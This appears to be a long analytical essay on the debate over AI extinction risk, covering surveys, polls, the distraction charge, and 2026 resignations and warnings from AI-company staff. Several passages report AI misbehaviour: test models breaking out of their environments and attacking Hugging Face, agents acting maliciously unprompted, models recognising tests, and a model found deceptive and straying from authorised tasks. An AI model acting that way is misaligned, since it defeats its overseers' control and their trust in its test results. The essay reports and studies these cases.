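Listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war also made the statement easier to sign. Most pandemics and most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so a reader could take "alongside" to mean that AI deserved some of the effort that governments put into other disasters. Someone who thought extinction had only a 1% chance could sign in good conscience, since a 1% chance of eight billion deaths means 80 million expected deaths. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the statement. This is good evidence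 that the public supported some action, but weak evidence of how likely people thought extinction was.

The nuclear half of the comparison has most influenced policy proposals. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. The proposals in them include an international inspectorate and controls on advanced computer chips, modelled on those for uranium and plutonium.

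The analogy with nuclear weapons fails in several places. A nuclear weapon has one use, while AI has thousands, most of them harmless, so a government cannot simply restrict it to a few licensed owners. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Private companies, rather than governments, do most of the work on AI. After Hiroshima it was clear what an atomic bomb could do, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone also has to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and fear of retaliation can deter them, but it would not restrain the uncontrollable AI system that many of the signatories feared.

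Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the two cases differ, because a failed nuclear policy can be a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make America's lead permanent. A treaty that froze one country's lead in AI would probably meet the same objection. But the analogy can also encourage the race it is meant to prevent, since most governments that came to see the atomic bomb as decisive built one if they could.

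### The distraction charge

In June 2023 Nature's editors argued in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, writing in Scientific American, wanted policy to rest on research into real harms, and dismissed many of the companies' publications as "junk science". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. By 2026 some critics went further and suspected the companies of using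 warnings of extinction as marketing.

*Nature*'s editors wanted people to discuss "actual risks" instead. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues much as Rabi did to Fermi in 1939 that even a small chance matters if the loss would be great enough. This answers the claim that a speculative risk deserves no attention, but not the claim that it draws attention away from something else.

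That claim depends on several steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one at a time. One is that warnings of extinction increased the hype and investment, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings. Another is that more investment draws attention away from present harms, but it might instead draw attention to them by making AI a bigger story.

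A made-up example shows why this last step matters. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about AI, all on present harms. Warnings of extinction then raise the total to 150, and a fifth of those articles, 30, are about extinction. The other 120 are about present harms, which is 20 more than before. If the total had stayed at 100, the same share for extinction would have left 80 articles on present harms. Critics are right that attention is limited, but the attention that extinction gets might come from football or the economy rather than from biased algorithms.

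### Three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

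Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be. If the distraction charge is right, people who have just read about extinction should be less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect of the extinction headlines, in points | Adjusted *P* |
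|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
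| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *P* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

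The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction, but did not consistently reduce their worry about anything else. The drop of 0.42 points in May is the only result that supports the distraction charge, and it disappeared in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. The University of Zurich led its press release with this secondary finding, under the title *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. But participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which may mean that many of them were not imagining the death of everyone on earth.

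The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that a frightening story pushes other worries out of a reader's mind. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered immediately. A rating scale also lets people be very worried about everything, while an editor with one front page or a minister with one budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional attention.

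### Editors, legislators and funders

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles about AI published from January 2022 to October 2024 by 115 news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used an AI model to find the articles that described effects of AI and to sort the negative effects into standard categories. The most common category was social, economic and environmental harm, which includes lost jobs. In the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about this category, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users.

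So extinction did not dominate the news in the period when the warnings were most prominent. But the sample leaves out paywalled articles, and a count of articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page. The count also cannot show what editors would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Earlier research on British headlines about AI, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, found, however, that alarming headlines often raised existential themes.

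Legislators paid attention to both kinds of risk. Critics quoted by Bareis and colleagues complain that talk of extinction has steered the American debate towards speculative threats, and point to a Californian bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but in the same month he signed 17 other bills on AI, on subjects such as faked videos and the labelling of machine-made images, so the long fight over SB 1047 did not stop California from legislating on present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models.

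A committee of the British House of Lords sided with the critics, calling the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warning that they must not distract policymakers, although it would not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. By the Paris summit in February 2025, less than two years after the extinction statement, governments had largely moved on from existential risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* supported this shift for now because resources were limited, but said policymakers still needed to understand the threat.

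Donors to AI safety mostly came to the subject because of existential risk, so much of their money would probably not have gone to work on biased algorithms otherwise. Other donors gave more to present harms after the warnings. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Existential risk is also still a small academic subject. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases and found only 81 peer-reviewed papers that were mainly about it and met their criteria. Much of the writing on AI safety appears elsewhere, but 81 papers are too few to have drawn much attention away from the rest of AI research.

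There is little evidence of distraction in the places where critics would most expect to find it. This does not prove that no distraction occurred, because nobody can observe the same years without the warnings. Some losses would also be hard to see, such as a meeting about biased software that a minister never held.

### Which warnings move people

Campaigners also have reason to ask what frightens the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each of the 15 questions showed four messages at random, and people picked the most and least compelling. They saw each message about three times on average. Unlike ordinary rating scales, this method forces people to choose between messages.

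Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most voter groups. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that very few people had searched for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

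Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public against catastrophic risks, so they would not have wanted to find that extinction is a poor message. But they tested only three versions of it, and a message that people find compelling in a survey may not get them to write to a politician. Their result makes the distraction charge less plausible where the public is concerned, since the weakest message is unlikely to draw attention away from the strongest. It may also tempt campaigners who fear extinction to talk about children instead. The public would then hear less than the campaigners believe, much as it did from the reticent climate scientists.

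A longer argument can have a larger effect on people who choose to listen. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had co-written on superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised objections, and both took questions. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from a range around 50% to one around 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The audience had come to hear a talk with an alarming title, and Soares co-wrote the study, so the figures are better evidence of how newcomers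 respond to a case for alarm than of whether the case is right.

### Five per cent or three per cent

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. It asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. For the mean to be so much higher, the more worried half must have averaged at least 27%. Many researchers thought the danger remote while a large minority thought it serious, so the field did not share a moderate concern.

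O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, seemed to find the opposite. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk. Only 10.6% named malicious use, the most common worry, and 5.1% named hype.

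A headline writer could conclude from these surveys that AI researchers see a one-in-twenty chance of extinction, or that hardly any of them worry about it, and both could be accurate. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and are all certain that criminals will misuse AI. Their median estimate for extinction would be 5%, but if asked for their single greatest worry, all 100 might say misuse and none would name extinction. The second question measures only which worry people rank first, and they can also be very worried about something they rank second.

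Each question has faults. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the earlier survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk and treated researchers as if they could see into the future. Van Erven, a participant, complained that it gave no account of how AI would kill everyone. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. The later survey splits similar worries into separate categories. Another 4.0% of respondents named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want and remain under their control. The team acknowledged in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

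Only about 5% of the people invited completed the later survey, and they may not be typical. Their answers were also nearly two years old when the results came out in March 2026, so researchers' views may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Someone can want this for reasons unrelated to extinction, but the result is hard to reconcile with a profession that sees little to worry about.

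Part of the disagreement is related to how familiar experts are with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea in Bostrom's book that most goals lead to the same intermediate steps. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

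In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast and locate their disagreements about existential risk. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and seldom about current facts or whether extinction would be bad. LeCun, for example, expects defences to improve along with the dangers, as they have with earlier technologies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final, leaving no chance to learn from it. More facts about today's systems will help settle the dispute only if they bear on these forecasts and causes.

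People inside AI companies expect faster progress than the public does. In August 2026 Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which published the study. 91% of the employees and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. More than half of the employees and 5% of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

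The main findings concern abilities and jobs, and do not show how likely either group thinks extinction is. Anthropic's staff see new models before anyone else, but people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job there, and staff profit if others come to agree. The pattern differs from that in nuclear power, where the experts were calmer than the public. By one measure, though, AI researchers in general were also calmer than the public. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 9% of them thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier poll.

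### A record of false alarms

People who dismiss the extinction warnings often say that such alarms have always been false. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner examined a similar claim about health and the environment. They collected 88 cases in which critics of precaution said governments had acted against a danger that did not exist. They judged only four to be false alarms: restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on irradiated food, the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the response to a disease of maize. Most of the others were real dangers, unsettled scientific questions, or alarms that had never led to regulation.

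The result is striking because critics had presumably chosen their best examples. However, Tickner is a well-known supporter of precaution, and another reviewer might have classified some cases differently. The review also defined false positives narrowly. Grey goo would not count, because nobody regulated it. The review therefore shows that critics overstate how often governments have regulated imaginary dangers. It does not show how often people who raise alarms are right, and none of the four genuine false positives involved a threat of extinction.

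The Y2K bug is harder to classify. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the year as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and air traffic control could fail. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong.

Programmers concluded that the repairs had worked. Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems. But these countries and businesses often relied less on old software, and many used programs that the manufacturers had already corrected. The predictions of general collapse were probably exaggerated, but the bug did cause some harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150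 of them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Engineers could find out which systems were vulnerable before the new year by setting a computer's clock forward.

Nobody can rehearse human extinction or look back on it. Anyone who checks the record will find that every warning of extinction was false, because nobody would be left to check if one had come true. Tegmark and Bostrom noted the same survivor effect in the argument about colliders. Even without this effect, the record would be weak evidence, since humanity would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 separate dangers that each had a 5% chance of causing extinction.

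This does not make any particular warning more likely to be true, so people have to judge each one by its mechanism, as physicists did with the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that researchers can still test parts of the AI scenario and ask experts for their judgment, but that the evidence does not support a precise date for extinction. A system might become dangerous by 2030, for example, but never be deployed or never get past the safeguards.

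### What AI still cannot do

Critics in 2023 based much of their case on what AI could not do. Hanna and Bender described GPT-4 as a text-synthesis machine and wrote of the "incoherent scripts" that AI produced. An essay in Noema called extinction by a rogue AI "a purely hypothetical threat" and described planning around forecasts of the distant future as impractical.

The claims that AI systems are incompetent are out of date. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems have since performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021, and have contributed new results to theoretical physics. In Anthropic's survey, 26% of Americans who use AI at work said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. An essayist in 2023 could reasonably doubt that such systems were close, but they arrived sooner than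 the doubters expected.

The critics have a better case when they doubt that AI is dangerous than when they doubt that it is competent. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts published in early 2026, found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what they would have to do much better: plan over long periods, hide their actions, evade oversight, gain access to real-world systems and resist being shut down. Axios added in September that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had recently acted maliciously without anyone telling them to. Such incidents are far less serious than extinction, but they involve some of the abilities on the list.

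## Warnings from inside AI companies in 2026 and the charge of marketing

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models they were testing had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share AI models. The damage was far from catastrophic, but the incidents alarmed many people who build AI. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone. Several colleagues publicly agreed, and the warning spread much further than similar earlier ones. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so critics suspected that the warnings were advertising.

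### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The number of signatories later passed 1,300 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it was risky to race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves, much as I. J. Good had imagined in 1965. He wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to set binding rules. Two days later OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

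Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same day. He was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

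Coxon also wrote that his colleagues were more frightened than they admitted. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he said that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said executives and senior researchers would "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he was right, they were like the climate scientists who published forecasts milder than their best guesses.

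Outsiders cannot check what people say in private, but three of Coxon's colleagues soon supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been less guarded than some executives and had already put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

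Hubinger's 10% estimate concerned future systems. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he considered current models low-risk, but a reader who saw only the 10% could easily miss this. Coxon also worried mainly about what would come next. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners". He added that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. Test results are less informative if a model might behave differently when it is not being tested.

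In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepted that both men were sincere but thought reporters had let them off lightly. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause human extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, which was already public knowledge. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his figure of 10%, which looked "plucked out of thin air" to Ball. Hubinger had offered it as his personal view, without a calculation others could examine. But the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts also gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of AI.

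Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed. By 12 September he had published an essay calling on leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that Amodei still planned to keep building. Amodei and Coxon largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a responsible person should go on working at the company.

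### Why this warning spread

Several more senior people had said similar things before and attracted far less attention, as Lichtenberg observed.

| Resignation | Date | Views of the post on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days, 169 million by 13 September |

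Coxon's post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's, though X can count several views from one person. Leike had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma had written that "the world is in peril". Coxon's argument was not obviously better than theirs, so the difference in views was probably due to the audience, the publicity or luck.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's recent mathematical breakthroughs made people more receptive. The timing of Leike's and Sharma's resignations fits this explanation, since both came before the summer's incidents. But the employees' letter in July came after the first incident and had more than a thousand signatures, and it still did not spread as Coxon's posts did.

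Anger about data centres may also have made people readier to share a post accusing the AI industry of recklessness. AI companies need these enormous buildings full of computers, which many Americans blame for rising electricity bills. Lichtenberg cites three sets of polls in which opposition became a majority in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre near them, which made data centres less welcome than nuclear plants. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. However, higher electricity bills don't give people a reason to believe that AI will kill everyone, and the anger was already widespread when the July letter appeared.

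Before he posted, Coxon arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal*. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast the day Coxon posted. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked campaigners to share the posts, but he thinks this was ordinary publicity rather than a mass political campaign, and that nobody involved expected such a response. Hubinger then gave reporters a number that could fit in a headline. By 17 September the story was partly about Coxon himself. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026), published by Hindustan Times, described him as the face of AI safety.

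Chance probably mattered too, because small differences in how readily people share a post can make a huge difference to its audience. Suppose that every 100 people who see a post lead 90 new people to see it, those 90 lead another 81, and so on. The total audience will be 10 times the initial one. If every 100 people lead 99 others to see it instead, a 10% increase in sharing, the total will be 100 times the initial audience. The incidents and the anger over data centres could therefore have produced 28 times as many views without making people 28 times more worried.

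We can't observe what would have happened in September without the incidents or the newspaper story, so their separate effects are unknown. The incidents and data centres had probably made a large availability cascade possible by July, while the publicity and luck determined which warning started it.

### What Americans told pollsters

A week after the resignation, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported concern from an even larger majority. YouGov had asked a similar question since 2023 and published the answers by political leaning in *Liberals are increasingly likely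 to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Politico*/Public First | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
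| YouGov | September | Concern that AI will cause the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

These questions measure different things. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough. *Politico*'s respondents had to decide for themselves whether a moderate risk meant 2% or 40%. Extinction was also not the main fear. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

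Support for a halt depended on which other answers a poll offered. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options. There, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most people wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

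Liberals and conservatives were less divided in 2023. In April of that year, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In another YouGov (2023) survey that November, 43% of 1,989 adults were. Over the year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, concern had risen by 19 percentage points among liberals and had hardly changed among conservatives.

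Conservatives may have followed President Trump, who promoted AI and dismissed warnings of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller in the *Politico* poll, where 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) notes that the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain" that it would.

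Coxon's post cannot explain most of the change since 2023. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The clearest evidence on timing comes from Quinnipiac, which asked the same question three times. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). After the resignation it was 53%. The question is not about extinction, but the answers show that opinion of AI worsened well before September and did not worsen further that month. The parties also differed in an earlier YouGov survey, in which 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end humanity.

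Coxon probably did more to get people talking about the subject than to change their minds. Before the episode, in a discussion published by the magazine The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take "a crisis" to make AI an important issue for voters. The summer's incidents and a single resignation came close to making it important to them without a crisis.

### Political reactions

Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP wanted to ban the development of "out-of-control" models. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing American senator, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that people would have to be morons to ignore experts who said such things. By early October, most American voters thought neither the Trump administration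 nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

Some of the measures people later connected with Coxon had begun before he resigned. Sanders had already been working on a bill to pause AI development. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, had opened its investigation that summer, and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had also moved that summer to restrict data centres, for reasons that had little to do with extinction.

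Other steps followed on 29 September, when Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House and several companies signed voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In November Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. The resignation may have hastened these steps, but the attack on Hugging Face was also a good reason for them. Even if politicians acted because of Coxon's warning, it could succeed only because others had already prepared proposals.

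### The warnings as advertising

In a 2021 essay on criti-hype, Lee Vinsel complained that some critics of technology believe companies' extravagant promises and recast them as threats. If a company boasts that its software can control what people think, for example, the critic warns that it will, and neither checks whether it can. Vinsel was writing about academics and journalists outside the industry, but in 2026 the people building the technology were issuing the warnings themselves, which gave critics more reason to suspect a motive.

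In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that fear helps sell AI. Because AI is extremely expensive to build and nobody yet knows whether customers will pay enough to justify the investment, companies need investors and customers to believe that the technology will be extraordinarily powerful. Saying that it could kill everyone makes it sound that powerful. Serazio jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". He notes that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. In his view, warnings can be sincere and still serve as advertising, "intentional or not".

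Anthropic had particular reasons to talk about danger. Its founders left OpenAI to start a company they presented as more responsible. The website The State of AI argues that naming the danger set Anthropic apart from its competitors with little downside. Its warnings also attracted staff, including Coxon, who joined because of the company's reputation for safety. If researchers prefer to work for an employer that shares their fears, warning of extinction can help a company hire the people it needs to compete.

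Frightening language can also hide ordinary failures. Reporters said OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She concluded that the company lacked proper security. Ball thinks that talk of rogue machines draws attention away from the people responsible for them. This is an example of criti-hype, because people can take a security failure as proof that the product is powerful.

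Other critics suspect that AI companies want regulation that would hurt their competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term usually refers to an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Regulation could hurt smaller competitors through fixed costs, for example. Suppose a law required every AI developer to pay $50 million for safety audits. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the audits would cost it about 0.3% of that. A new company with only $50 million would have to spend all of it on the audits. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as in Amodei's proposals, which apply to the leading companies. But a company about to outgrow such an exemption may still find it harder to catch up than one that grew before the rule existed.

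The charge of regulatory capture can be true even if no one is lying about extinction, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Established airlines, for instance, may benefit from safety rules that new airlines struggle to meet, but passengers benefit too. The proposed tests and limits should therefore be judged by whether they would reduce the danger and whom they would burden.

### What it costs to give a warning

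People can judge a speaker's sincerity partly by what the speaker loses by giving the warning. A costly signal is a statement or act that would bring large losses to someone who did not believe what it conveys. In a hypothetical group of 200 employees at an AI company, 100 believe that AI could kill everyone, and the other 100 do not believe this but might say it for publicity.

| | Believers who give the warning | Non-believers who give the warning | Chance that a person who warns is a believer |
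|---|---|---|---|
| The warning is free | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 57% |
| The warning costs a fortune in shares | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 95% |

Before any warning, a given employee has a 50% chance of being a believer. A warning that requires no sacrifice raises that only to 57% (80 out of 140), because non-believers are nearly as likely to give one. A warning that requires a large sacrifice raises it to 95% (20 out of 21). Most believers also stay silent when the sacrifice is large, so silence is weak evidence of disbelief. Of the 179 employees who stay silent in that case, 80, or 45%, are believers. The many researchers who stayed at Anthropic may therefore be as worried as Coxon was.

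Coxon's resignation cost him his Anthropic shares. Employees receive them after six months, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. The company was then hoping for a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and if he had wanted only publicity, he could have waited two months and kept the shares. He still owned part of OpenAI, which might gain from a belief that AI is powerful, but he had just accused OpenAI of irresponsibility. He also became famous, which some people would value more than money. On balance, giving up the shares is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it is not evidence about the motives of executives who kept theirs.

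Signing the July letter required a much smaller sacrifice. Signatories kept their jobs and had the protection of being part of a large group. They asked for measures that would apply to the whole industry, so their own companies would not fall behind, though slower development might still have reduced the value of their shares. More than 1,300 people signed, which is hard to explain as a marketing department's publicity stunt. Hubinger and Marks took a somewhat greater risk by contradicting their employer's careful tone shortly before it sold shares.

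Companies can send costly signals by giving up sales. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. *The Wall Street Journal* had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks its users had authorised. A delay is expensive when competitors are close behind. However, customers do not want a deceptive model, and OpenAI was under close scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

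Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given up sales by not offering the public Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. Sceptics could reasonably recall GPT-2, which had turned out to be too weak to do much harm. Holding back a product can also make it seem more desirable.

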